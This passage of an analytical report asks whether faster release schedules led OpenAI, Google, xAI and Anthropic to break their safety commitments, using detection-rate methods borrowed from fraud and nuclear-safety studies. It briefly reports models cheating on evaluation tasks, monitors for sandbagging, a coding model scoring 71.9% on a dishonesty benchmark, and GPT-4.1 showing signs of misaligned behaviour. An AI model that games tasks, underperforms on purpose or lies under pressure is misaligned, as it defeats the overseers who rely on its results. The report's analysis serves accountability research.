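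They then used this rate to estimate how common securities fraud is. In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing 3.4% by 0.33 gives 10%, with an interval of 7% to 14%. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for the possibility that either assumption is wrong. The frauds are also allegations that companies settled out of court, so the count includes disputed cases, as a lapse record does.

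### How well the Andersen assumptions hold

Dyck and colleagues tested whether Andersen's clients had cheated more than other companies between 1998 and 2000. Auditors exposed fraud at 1.9% of Andersen's clients and 2.0% of other companies. These similar rates alone are weak evidence that the two groups cheated equally often, because a lax auditor's clients might have cheated more and been caught less. The researchers therefore also used two scores that predict manipulation from a company's published accounts, whether or not anyone catches it. Andersen's clients scored no worse on either. Enron was based in Houston, so the researchers also compared similar companies within Texas and again found no significant difference.

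Restatements were somewhat more common among Andersen's clients (16.4%) than among other auditors' clients (13.7%). The gap could easily be due to chance. But if Andersen's clients really did commit about a fifth more misconduct, the detection rate based on restatements would be 0.40 instead of 0.34.

A placebo test repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, after the extra scrutiny should have faded. If the groups no longer differed, the ratio of their exposed shares should be about 1. It was close to 1 for enforcement actions by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), at 0.98, and for restatements, at 1.12. For securities fraud lawsuits it was 0.63, which was not significantly different from 1, but the estimate was too imprecise to be reassuring.

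The researchers also recalculated the detection rates without particular industries, in case Andersen's clients were concentrated in fraud-prone industries. The rate based on restatements stayed between 0.31 and 0.37. The rate for frauds exposed by auditors doubled to 0.59 when they left out communications and transport, another sign that it rests on few cases.

The assumption that added scrutiny exposed every fraud is almost certainly false, and the error makes the estimate of undetected fraud too low. If new auditors and others found only 80% of the frauds at former clients, the true detection rate in normal times would be 0.33 × 0.8, or about 0.26. Nearly three-quarters of fraud would then go undetected, and about 13% of large companies would be committing securities fraud each year. Scandals such as Enron's probably increased scrutiny of other companies too, which would make the normal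 detection rate look higher than it was and further lower the estimate of undetected fraud.

For this reason, Dyck and colleagues call the undetected share a lower bound. They found higher detection rates for securities fraud lawsuits (0.47) and SEC enforcement actions (0.52), but argue that both are probably too high because a new auditor is less likely to uncover such cases. Using a detection rate of 0.47 would lower the headline estimate of annual securities fraud from 10% of large companies to 7%.

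The lower bound still depends on Andersen's clients and other companies having been equally honest. If Andersen's clients had committed fraud one and a half times as often, the true detection rate would be 0.5, and the published estimate would overstate how much fraud goes undetected. The tests make a difference that large unlikely but cannot rule out a smaller one.

### French reactors and the candour of self-reports

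The Andersen researchers studied misconduct that outsiders had exposed. Much of what outsiders know about AI developers comes from the companies themselves, which adds another complication. Bizet and colleagues studied it at French nuclear plants, where managers must report significant safety events to the regulator. The number they report is a product of three things:

reported events = actual events × share the manager notices × share the manager declares

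A nuclear plant may report few incidents because it is safe, because its managers miss problems, or because they hide them. Since 2006, French law has required every district with a nuclear plant to fund a local commission that questions managers and informs residents. Commissions cannot enforce safety rules, but the better-funded ones can hire independent experts. Their annual budgets ranged from about €4,000 to €198,000. A better-funded commission could lead managers to run the plant more carefully, which would reduce reports, or to hide less, which would increase them.

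To separate these effects, the researchers used events that managers cannot hide, such as automatic shutdowns, which the regulator will learn of because they change a reactor's electricity output. They also used data on how reliably each reactor ran, which should improve if local monitoring made plants safer. If reports rise while reliability and the number of events that can't be hidden stay about the same, the more likely explanation is that managers are reporting more openly.

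Safety might also affect budgets, because a district may spend more on monitoring a plant it worries about. Bizet and colleagues therefore used errors in each district's revenue forecasts. A district that collects less money than it expected may cut the commission's grant for reasons unrelated to the reactor. The researchers used only the budget changes that these errors predict, so they could treat the changes in monitoring as roughly random.

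The researchers found that an extra €2,000 a year increased managers' compliance with the reporting rules by about 1%, but they found no significant increase in safety care. Closer monitoring therefore led plants to report more events without any detectable change in safety. The researchers could have missed a modest improvement, because reactors averaged only about one event a year that managers could not hide, and commission budgets were available for only about half of the possible combinations of reactor and year.

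### What would take the inspectors' place for AI developers

The one-third detection rate does not apply to AI, because it differs even between groups of listed companies. For securities fraud lawsuits, Dyck and colleagues estimated a rate of 0.47 among large companies and 0.29 among smaller ones. The rate is probably lower for smaller companies because lawyers have less to gain from suing them.

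Applying the Andersen method to AI companies would require many more firms than the twelve that METR found with safety frameworks at the end of 2025. Suppose added scrutiny of four of them exposed a lapse at one, and outsiders found a lapse at one of the other eight. The estimated detection rate would be 0.5 (1/8 divided by 1/4), but finding a lapse at a second of the four firms would halve it to 0.25. Analysts could count releases instead of firms, but releases from the same company are not independent. For example, OpenAI's decision about which policy to report against led to allegations about several releases.

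The cause of the scrutiny also matters. Scrutiny of AI developers rose suddenly in 2026, but it followed incidents involving their own systems, so there is little reason to assume that the most closely watched firms had behaved like the rest. A closer parallel to Arthur Andersen would be the failure of an outside testing firm that several developers had used, because journalists and watchdogs would have reason to recheck the releases it had tested, whatever they thought of the developers.

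Feinstein's method faces a different obstacle with AI, because watchdogs and reporters choose whom to watch. If one watchdog studies OpenAI more closely than anyone else does, its diligence and OpenAI's conduct are as hard to separate as the lax inspector and North. Suspicion also affects how hard people look. When Feinstein allowed for this in the tax data, he estimated a strong correlation (0.8) between the unexplained parts of evasion and detection, and the examiners' detection rates moved closer together. He estimated this from thousands of cases, far more than any watchdog has for AI releases.

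The missing data would be a log of reviews that records who checked which release against which commitment, how long they spent, and what they found, including when they found nothing. Each release would need at least two reviewers, and each reviewer would need to cover several developers. Assigning releases at random would stop reviewers from choosing the ones they already suspect. Wang and colleagues came close to this arrangement with their double scoring, but they did not look for lapses at each release.

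A watchdog could start such a log using only public documents, and even an imperfect log would help show whether lapses are more common when releases come faster. Suppose a reviewer finds lapses in 6% of a developer's releases in slow periods and 9% in fast ones. If she detects the same share of lapses in both, the true chance of a lapse is 1.5 times as high in fast periods, whether she detects 30% of lapses or 90%.

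That calculation fails if haste also makes lapses harder to find, for example because a rushed system card contains less information to check. If the reviewer detects 60% of lapses in slow periods and 40% in fast ones, the true chance of a lapse more than doubles, from 10% to 22.5%.

Counting only lapses that a developer cannot hide would avoid this problem, as counting automatic shutdowns does for French reactors. Anyone can see whether a system card came out with the model and whether it contains the risk tiers the developer promised. If someone checks every release, the detection rate for these lapses should be close to 100% at any pace of release. But visible lapses may be a poor guide to hidden ones, since a developer in a hurry might finish the visible paperwork and cut back on testing.

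Auditors with access to internal records could look for undetected lapses by examining a random sample of past releases, much as Feinstein proposed giving reference cases to the best tax examiners. If they found lapses in 12 of 40 releases and outsiders had already reported 4 of those, the public detection rate would be about a third. Sampling fast and slow periods separately would show whether detection changes with release pace. Developers would have to agree to this, or a regulator would have to require it.

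## OpenAI's slower and faster releases, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI is the developer best suited to a within-firm comparison, because reporters, outside testers and the company itself have documented both its slow and its fast periods. It released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o fourteen months later. In the first nine months of 2026, it released five major models. If a faster pace makes each release riskier, the later releases should have more lapses each. They do have slightly more alleged lapses, but the allegations from 2026 mostly concern how OpenAI interpreted its own rules, and only those from 2024 and 2025 concern a shortage of time.

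### The record, release by release

Most of the testing times in the table come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which lists how long outside testers had each model before launch. The six months for GPT-4 and the complaints about o3 come from an April 2025 Financial Times report, which Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) and other outlets summarised. A Washington Post report, reprinted in the Sun Journal, described the rush before GPT-4o. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) covered the missing card for GPT-4.1. The Midas Project made the allegations from 2026. METR tests how well models can work on their own, and SecureBio, a nonprofit, tests whether they could help someone cause biological harm.

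| Release | Date | Days since the row above | Reported testing time | System card on launch day | Alleged lapse, and who alleged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | – | Up to six months | Yes | – |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 426 | One week for catastrophic-risk tests; about 2.5 months for outside testers | No | Rushed tests: three people, to the Washington Post |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 122 | 6 days (METR) | Yes | – |
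| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 168 | 7 days (METR) | Yes | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 46 | – | No card | Missing card: TechCrunch |
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | 2 | 15 days or three weeks (METR); under a week for some testers | Yes | Thin tests: eight people, to the Financial Times |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 113 | Three weeks (METR) | Yes | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 104 | Two weeks (METR) | Yes | – |
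| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 78 | – | Yes | Missing safeguards: the Midas Project |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 | – | Yes | – |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 36–56 | 8 days (SecureBio) | Yes | – |
| GPT-5.6 | June (preview) and July 2026 | About 60 | – | Card lacks risk tiers | Missing tiers: the Midas Project |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About 60 | – | Card lacks risk tiers | Missing tiers: the Midas Project |

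A dash means there is no published figure or prominent allegation. The table leaves out GPT-4 Turbo, o1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and several smaller models, so OpenAI released models more often than the table shows.

The share of releases that drew an allegation rose from 33% (one of three) in 2023 and 2024 to 40% (two of five) in 2025 and 60% (three of five) in 2026, while OpenAI was speeding up. With so few releases, this rise means little. If the four allegations from the first and last periods had fallen at random among those periods' eight releases, at least three would have landed in 2026 half the time. The missing tiers at GPT-5.6 and Astra also seem to stem from one decision about which policy to report against. Counting them as one lapse lowers the 2026 rate to 40%, the same as in 2025.

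All three rates are probably too high. The table includes GPT-4.1 because somebody complained about it, but omits uneventful releases such as GPT-5.2.

Whether a system card came out on launch day is a fairer measure, because anyone can check it and OpenAI has published cards since GPT-4. OpenAI improved on this measure as it released models faster. The GPT-4o card describes outside testing that continued until late June 2024, six weeks after launch, so OpenAI must have published the card later. GPT-4.1 never got a card, and the card for Deep Research, which is not in the table, came out weeks late in February 2025. All five releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 had cards at launch. California's law may explain why the last three were on time, since from January 2026 it required a summary of risk assessments by the day of deployment, but it cannot explain GPT-5 or GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which came out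 before it took effect.

### The rush before GPT-4o and o3

The strongest evidence that rushing harmed safety work at OpenAI comes from people who were there. In the summer of 2023, the company promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously. Three people told the Washington Post that the following spring, members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry through a new testing procedure for catastrophic risks so that GPT-4o could launch on the May date OpenAI's leaders had set. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, the team had one week for these tests. OpenAI had invited staff to the launch party before the tests began, and one of the three people said, "We basically failed at the process." Windows Central reports that a company spokeswoman acknowledged to the Post that the launch had been stressful.

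This episode is hard to explain by release frequency alone, because GPT-4o followed the longest gap in the table. Even counting from GPT-4 Turbo, announced in November 2023, the gap was about six months. GPT-4 came out only 104 days after ChatGPT, but its testing had begun months before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI can prepare several models at once, so the time between two launches does not determine how long it tests the second. A fixed launch date, combined with a procedure the safety team had not used before, hurried the team in 2024. Launch dates may tend to be tighter when releases are frequent, but infrequent releases can have equally tight ones.

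The Financial Times report came out on 11 April 2025, five days before o3's release. It drew on eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), and said staff and outside groups had recently had "just days" for evaluations. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some had less than a week. GPT-4's testers had up to six months. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said its dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. If such capabilities took as long to find in newer models, a test lasting a few days would usually miss them.

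Eight sources are a lot for a story of this kind, and they blamed competition, directly linking pace to conduct. But short tests are not in themselves a lapse, since OpenAI's promise to the White House set no minimum length for tests. The report's closest allegation to a broken promise concerns the depth of the tests. OpenAI had committed to checking whether someone could adapt its models for misuse, such as making biological weapons. One way to check is to fine-tune a model, or train it further on specialised material, and see what it can then do. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini, for example, includes a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models.

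Fine-tuning tests need custom datasets and outside experts, so a team with only a few days would probably drop them. OpenAI answered that no standard requires these tests and that it discloses what it does. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o3 in the same week, so its staff, its competitors and press attention were practically the same for both. It published a long card for o3 but none for GPT-4.1, and told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get its own because it was "not a frontier model". On this account, OpenAI decided that the model did not warrant a card, and more time would not have changed that decision. The staff who write cards may have been busy with o3, but nobody has reported that. The omission may have mattered. According to *GPT 4.1*, a copy of a Wikipedia article,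 two outside teams later found signs that GPT-4.1 was more prone to misaligned behaviour than GPT-4o.

### One tester's access and the whole of the testing

The six months of testing for GPT-4 and the eight days for GPT-5.5 are not comparable, so they do not show that OpenAI cut its testing by more than 95%. Testing of GPT-4 as a whole lasted roughly six months, while the eight days cover only the time that one outside group, SecureBio, spent on two versions of GPT-5.5, from 2 to 9 April 2026. OpenAI's own staff and other outside groups may have tested GPT-5.5 for much longer.

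Reported testing times can differ widely even for a single model. The catastrophic-risk tests of GPT-4o took a week, but outside testers had access to versions of the model from early March, about ten weeks before the launch. A reporter could truthfully have written that OpenAI tested GPT-4o for a week or for more than two months.

miclchen compiled the list with the help of an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, then spot-checked and corrected the results, and advises readers to consult the original documents. The list covers only models for which somebody published a duration, so it may not represent normal practice. It quotes the sources' own words, which brings out how loose some of the figures are. For GPT-4, OpenAI said that it began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, seven months before launch, but not how long they had the model. For o3, OpenAI writes in the system card that METR's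 work spanned 15 days, while METR writes that it took "only three weeks".

METR did not mean by that "only" that OpenAI had given it less time than before, according to a correction in All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, a reworded copy of a TechCrunch story. Many readers had understood it that way. The list supports the correction. METR had o1-preview for 6 days and the smaller o1-mini for 12 before evaluations ended in September 2024, and it had GPT-4.5 for 7 days in February 2025. It then had at least 15 days for o3, three weeks for GPT-5 and two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

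Following one tester over time is the closest to a like-for-like comparison that the public data allow. METR had more time with OpenAI's models in 2025 than in 2024, while OpenAI was releasing models faster. The fall in testing time from months to days that the Financial Times reported was therefore not uniform. By the time the newspaper reported it, the fall may have ended for METR, or may never have applied to it. This doesn't refute the report, whose sources included OpenAI's own staff and groups other than METR.

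METR's page *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists no report on an OpenAI model between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in between, all within about three months. The page also lists no report on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may not have offered access, METR may have been busy with other work, or the two may have agreed on tests that they did not publish. To judge whether testing shrank in OpenAI's fastest period, an analyst would have to rely on SecureBio's eight days, which can't be compared with any earlier SecureBio figure.

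Access time can also overstate how long a tester worked on the model the public got. According to METR's dated log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI gave it an early version on 4 November 2025 and a second on 7 November, and said on 11 November that the second was final. On 12 November, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the second version and that METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. Everything in METR's published report dates from after this warning, except some results labelled as coming from the early version. METR nominally had two weeks, but only two days passed between the warning and the preliminary report it sent OpenAI on 14 November, and a week between the warning and the launch.

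### What evaluators can do with more time

Short testing periods limit what outside evaluators can do, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. In one to three weeks, evaluators can try basic prompts, run public benchmarks and probe for weaknesses with existing tools, but this often turns up only the obvious problems. They usually can't design a new test, adapt an old one to the model, build the software that lets the model show its full ability, or repeat a test that failed for technical reasons. With more time, they can do all of this and repeat each test often enough to tell a real result from chance.

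The main danger of a short test is therefore that evaluators will miss a model's dangerous ability. A safety framework then requires no safeguard, because on paper the model has not reached the threshold. Such a failure might never be recorded as a lapse, because the developer has followed its procedure and outsiders see a card that reports a low risk. If this is the main effect of haste, counting lapses will understate the harm it does.

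Under the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of the gravest risks. Among OpenAI models with published figures for how long METR or SecureBio had access, only GPT-5 comes close to that. METR received its first version of the model on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before the launch, but its active work took three weeks and it may not have had access throughout. SecureBio had GPT-5.5 for eight days, six of them weekdays.

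Charnock and colleagues base their account on published evaluation reports, earlier research and talks with experts. They did not run an experiment comparing teams given one week with teams given four, so nobody knows how many dangerous abilities the extra weeks would reveal. They also assume the number of testers stays the same, so more days mean more hours of expert work. They note that if evaluators start early, the model may change so much before launch that they have tested the wrong version. The warning about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how this can happen even within two weeks.

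OpenAI defended its shorter testing by telling the Financial Times that it had automated some of its tests and could therefore finish sooner. This implies that a day of testing yields more now than it did in 2023. For three weeks of testing to match six months, each day would have to yield almost nine times as much. That gain would be large but not absurd, since GPT-4's testers were inventing many of their methods and later testers could reuse them.

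METR's own work partly supports OpenAI here. To find out whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had cheated on its tasks, METR had another model read the records of 385 attempts. The model flagged 27, and staff who read those found real cheating in 14. People would have needed far longer to read all 385. The same monitor caught 95% of known cases from other models. Automated reading is less reliable for subtler problems, though. In an earlier trial, METR's monitor for deliberate underperformance caught only 79% of the examples METR had constructed.

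OpenAI also has more testers working at once. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI used nine outside groups for GPT-5, and that the longest continuous access any of them had was between two and three weeks. Nine groups with three weeks each would do 27 weeks of work, slightly more than one group could do in six months. But most probably had less time, and GPT-4 had many testers too. Parallel work also cannot fully replace sequential work, because more teams running the standard tests will not help a tester who needs to see a surprising result before she can design the test that explains it.

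Another argument for OpenAI's iterative deployment is that frequent releases make each step smaller. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance centre at Oxford, told Fortune (2025) that the approach works best when a company deploys models very often. If a new model is only slightly more capable than the last, most of what testers learned about the last one still holds. METR reasoned this way about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated that the model could succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person about 2 hours 40 minutes, up from 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. METR judged this a low-risk improvement in line with the existing trend, so its more extensive work on GPT-5 still applied.

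That argument is sound for small steps, but OpenAI's testing time doesn't seem to have depended much on the size of the step. According to OpenAI's card for o3, METR found that the model's abilities exceeded its projections from earlier trends. METR also caught o3 cheating in about 1% of all attempts, and in 5 of 24 attempts at one task. By OpenAI's reasoning, a model like that needed longer tests than a minor update, but METR had about as long to test o3 as it later had for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In *Progress Report June-August 2025*, METR says that automated monitoring and written assurances from OpenAI made its GPT-5 results more trustworthy, but it expects to need considerable further work as models improve. It also could not verify those assurances.

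Better tools probably make some short tests adequate, especially for minor updates. They are a weaker justification for short tests of models that depart from the trend. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to settle this, such as how often its automated tests miss problems that longer testing later finds.

### Why the 2026 allegations are weak evidence about pace

GPT-5.3-Codex drew the most serious allegation of early 2026, but the dispute is over how to read a sentence in OpenAI's framework. The question is whether a "High" cybersecurity rating alone requires safeguards against misalignment, or whether the model must also be able to work autonomously for long periods, as OpenAI maintains. Gallagher adds that OpenAI says in the introduction to the model's safety report that it is "activating associated safeguards", and that the company says it has no robust way to evaluate long-range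 autonomy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz both concluded that the framework's wording was unambiguous.

OpenAI's position has a weakness even if its reading is right. A company that cannot measure long-range autonomy well cannot be confident that a model lacks it, or that the safeguards are not due. A slower company might have built the missing test or rewritten the sentence before releasing the model, so haste could have contributed. But OpenAI had published this version of its framework in April 2025, nearly ten months earlier, and a company that wants to avoid a burdensome safeguard can read its rules generously at any speed. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly put the same kind of safeguard in place for models it uses internally. Because the dispute lasted for months and came back with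 a later model, it looks more like the result of a settled policy than of a step skipped in a hurry.

The missing risk tiers for GPT-5.6 and Astra also seem to result from how OpenAI interprets its own policies. Filling in four tiers would take little time once the tests were done, so lack of time is probably not why OpenAI left them out.

Of the six releases in the table with an allegation, only GPT-4o and o3 drew complaints about time. Both came out before OpenAI's fastest release period. If we count all six alike, we would blame pace for lapses that seem to have other causes.

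### What else changed between 2023 and 2026

OpenAI made more safety commitments over time. When it released GPT-4, it had no safety framework to breach and had not yet made its commitments to the White House. Both were in place by the launch of GPT-4o. OpenAI published the second version of its framework the day before it released o3, which was the first model launched under the new rules, according to OpenAI's system card. California's law took effect in January 2026, and the risk tiers followed in May.

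The models also became capable enough for more of these promises to apply. In April 2025 OpenAI judged that o3 did not reach "High" in any category it tracks, and ten months later it rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" in cybersecurity.

More people were also scrutinizing OpenAI, including some former employees. The Post and the Financial Times relied on insiders for their reports. When safety staff leave a company, it has fewer people who can test its models, and reporters have more potential sources. Departures can therefore raise both the chance of a lapse and the chance that it is detected. OpenAI lost several senior safety staff from 2024 onwards, so an increase in reported lapses after that date could reflect either effect.

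OpenAI also slowed down in response to risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed Astra in August 2026 because it feared hackers could use the model to outpace human defenders. OpenAI said it also paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards. Part of the gap before Astra was therefore due to the company considering the model dangerous. An analyst who classed Astra as a slow release and noted its missing tiers would wrongly conclude that slowing down does not help.

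Comparing only releases that came close together holds many of these factors roughly constant. GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 all came out between February and April 2026, under the same law and the same framework. GPT-5.3-Codex drew the prominent allegation although it had the longest gap before it, 78 days against 28 for GPT-5.4 and at most 56 for GPT-5.5. This is the opposite of what we would expect if faster releases caused more lapses. But GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model with a "High" rating in cybersecurity, and the first model to trigger a rule is the one most likely to start an argument about what the rule means. Three releases are too few to separate these explanations.

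The table omits one alleged lapse from the slow period because it did not involve a launch. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI systems far more capable than people. Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) cites sources who say the team never received it. If they are right, OpenAI failed to keep the promise during the fourteen months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, when it was releasing major models more slowly than at any time since. The company's priorities would explain that failure better than a crowded release schedule would.

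## Google, xAI and Anthropic: testing firm culture as the explanation

OpenAI's record suggests that its priorities mattered at least as much as its pace, but one company's history can't show whether another would have behaved better at the same speed. Google, xAI and Anthropic allow a rough comparison. If culture matters independently of pace, companies that release at similar speeds should still differ in how they treat their commitments. They seem to differ, most clearly in xAI's case, but the evidence is limited to a handful of episodes, and the companies changed their commitments over time.

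### Measuring culture from outside

Of the six domains in the Future of Life Institute's index, governance and accountability comes closest to grading culture. The institute's reviewers gave Anthropic a B in this domain, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C- and xAI an F. One of the domain's four indicators is whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. The other three are whether the company publishes its whistleblowing policy, how good that policy is, and how the company has treated staff who raised concerns.

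Companies with good whistleblowing policies did not always treat staff well. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but the company had enforced a non-disparagement agreement. The reviewers also found that conduct fell short of policy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba. xAI (2025) promised in its August framework that employees could report breaches anonymously and without retaliation, but outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has done so. At companies with no known complaints, staff may be satisfied, or they may be afraid to speak.

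Resignations seem to be firmer evidence, since nobody disputes that Leike and Robinson left OpenAI, but the number of resignations depends partly on how many safety staff a company has. The institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so a simple count could make xAI look healthier than OpenAI. A better measure would be the share of safety staff who leave each year, compared with the share of other staff who leave. Employees' accounts can also mislead, because those who resign in protest are probably unhappier than most, and those who stay may own shares in the company.

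All these measures can lead to circular reasoning. If a critic infers from xAI's lapses that its culture is weak, that weak culture can't then be used to explain the same lapses. The institute's reviewers saw a list of each company's safety incidents, and several criticised companies for weakening their promises, so a low grade may partly reflect the conduct it is supposed to explain.

One remedy is to grade each firm's culture first and then count its later lapses. The institute's winter 2025 edition gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C and xAI a D. Gallagher alleges new breaches at OpenAI and Google in the following months, but none at xAI. The grades therefore predicted lapses poorly, although a few months is a short test and watchdogs may have looked harder at the larger companies.

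### Google's late documents

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 as its most capable model yet, but without a model card. It still had not published one by April 9, according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). Google had promised the White House in 2023 to publish a report on every major release more powerful than the current state of the art. It had since made similar promises to the G7 and at the Seoul summit.

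A spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that the report was "forthcoming". The spokesperson did not say whether the British or American government institutes had tested it, though Google had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute. The White House wording that Nolan and Kahn quote sets no deadline, so Google could argue that it kept the promise by publishing a late card. But a report that comes weeks after launch can't help people decide whether to use the model in those weeks.

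The February 2026 dispute over Deep Think also concerned what Google had published. Google first said the updated mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, but a week after the update it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher takes this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on the new model, which would mean the public used an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

If so, Google's first answer was misleading. But Google published the new card so quickly that it had also probably done much of the testing before the Deep Think update, as it later claimed. By Google's account, it tested both models but launched them before publishing the results. A short delay to the launches would probably have prevented both complaints.

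It is less clear whether Google had sped up before these launches. SwiftAlerts shows no acceleration until the second quarter of 2026, after both of them, but the gaps between launches varied a lot. Google released Gemini 1.5 in February 2024, Gemini 2.0 ten months later in December, and Gemini 2.5 Pro three and a half months after that. It then took eight months to release Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, and just under three more to update Deep Think.

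Both disputed launches therefore followed short gaps, while Gallagher reports no complaint about Gemini 3 Pro, which followed a long one. This fits a cadence effect, but three launches are too few to establish one. It also fits a lasting habit of leaving the safety report to be finished after launch, which would cause trouble mainly when launches are close together. Pace and culture would then both be causes.

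Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Nolan and Kahn that companies that break such basic promises "are clearly releasing models too quickly". He may be right, but he infers haste from the missing reports, which is as circular as inferring a bad culture from them.

Other companies fell short in the same few months, including OpenAI with Deep Research and GPT-4.1, and critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 too brief. Similar failures at several companies at about the same time probably have a common cause. Competition and politics are both candidates. The companies had made their promises to the Biden administration, and the Trump administration had made clear that it would regulate AI more lightly. Every company, whatever its culture, therefore probably risked less by breaking its promises.

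### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI's late framework is hard to blame on a crowded release schedule. The company had nine months to write it before the February 2025 deadline, and the work did not depend on finishing any particular model. By that date it had only a draft that, according to Gallagher, consisted largely of placeholders. Inexperience may have played a part, since xAI was founded only in 2023.

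With Grok Code Fast 1, xAI broke a 50% limit on the dishonesty rate in the MASK benchmark, which compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days after the framework that set the limit, reported a rate of 71.9% for the final version of the model, which was also higher than the rate for the earlier Grok 4.

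xAI wrote that the result raised no serious concerns because it did not expect many people to use a coding model as a general assistant. It suggested that its safety training was partly responsible, having taught the model to answer any question that showed no clear intent to do something prohibited. It also ran the test without the coding software through which people would normally use the model, so the score may say little about ordinary use.

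But the framework had no exception for coding models. xAI also acknowledged in the card that people could use the model as a general-purpose chatbot, and gave this as its reason for running nearly all the tests it had run on Grok 4. Gallagher adds that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on their own, such as coding agents.

Some critics doubt that the limit was worth having. One commenter on *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls lying under pressure "near-totally unrelated to misalignment risk". The breach may therefore have done little harm, but it is still evidence of how seriously xAI took its own rules.

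xAI was not releasing models unusually fast. It launched Grok 3 in February 2025, Grok 4 in July, Grok Code Fast 1 in late August and Grok 4.1 in November. OpenAI released at least five models in the same period, and its disputed cases from that year concerned thin tests and a missing card, not a published score that broke a numerical limit.

Haste may still have contributed. Grok Code Fast 1 came out only seven weeks after Grok 4, and lowering its dishonesty rate would probably have required more training. But xAI could have added a sentence to the framework exempting coding models, which would have taken almost no time. Instead, xAI (2025) repeated the limit unchanged in the next version, four months after the breach.

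Lack of time therefore explains little here, because xAI had run the test and published the score. A better explanation is the institute's reviewers' finding that xAI has no procedure linking a breached threshold to the decision to release, and nobody with defined authority over that decision. Such a gap would cause lapses at any pace of release. But the reviewers may have had this breach in mind, so their finding is not fully independent evidence.

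Grok 4.1 Thinking, a version of the November model, then scored 49%, just within the limit. That result fits a fixed culture less well. xAI may have started paying attention to the limit after a watchdog publicised the breach, in which case scrutiny changed its conduct as well as its record. The score could also have fallen for unrelated reasons.

### Anthropic's short tests

Anthropic has released the most major models, according to SwiftAlerts, and also has the highest governance grade. Gallagher criticizes Anthropic for changing its policy but does not allege that it broke the policy at a release. If pace alone determined lapses, Anthropic should have one of the worst records.

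However, outside testers had little time with its models. miclchen collected the figures below. The UK and US institutes are government bodies that test AI models, and Apollo Research is a private group that tests them for deceptive behaviour.

| Model | Launch | Reported time for outside testers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR: about a week |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | UK institute and Apollo: less than a week |
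| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | UK institute: 8 days; US institute: one week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | UK institute: 3 working days; US institute: one week |

All these periods are far shorter than the European code's 20 business days. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop. Neither miclchen nor Gallagher claims Anthropic had promised testers more time, so the short access is not a lapse.

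The time between releases does not by itself explain how long outside testers had with each model. The UK institute had six weekdays with Opus 4.5, which came out 56 days after Sonnet 4.5, but only three with Opus 4.6, which came out 73 days after Opus 4.5. Differences in governance don't explain the length of access well either. Anthropic now has a higher governance grade than OpenAI, but in February 2025 METR had about a week with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and seven days with OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

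Anthropic's governance may do more to prevent visible lapses, such as missing documents, than to give outside testers time. If so, its better record would overstate how much safer its releases are.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

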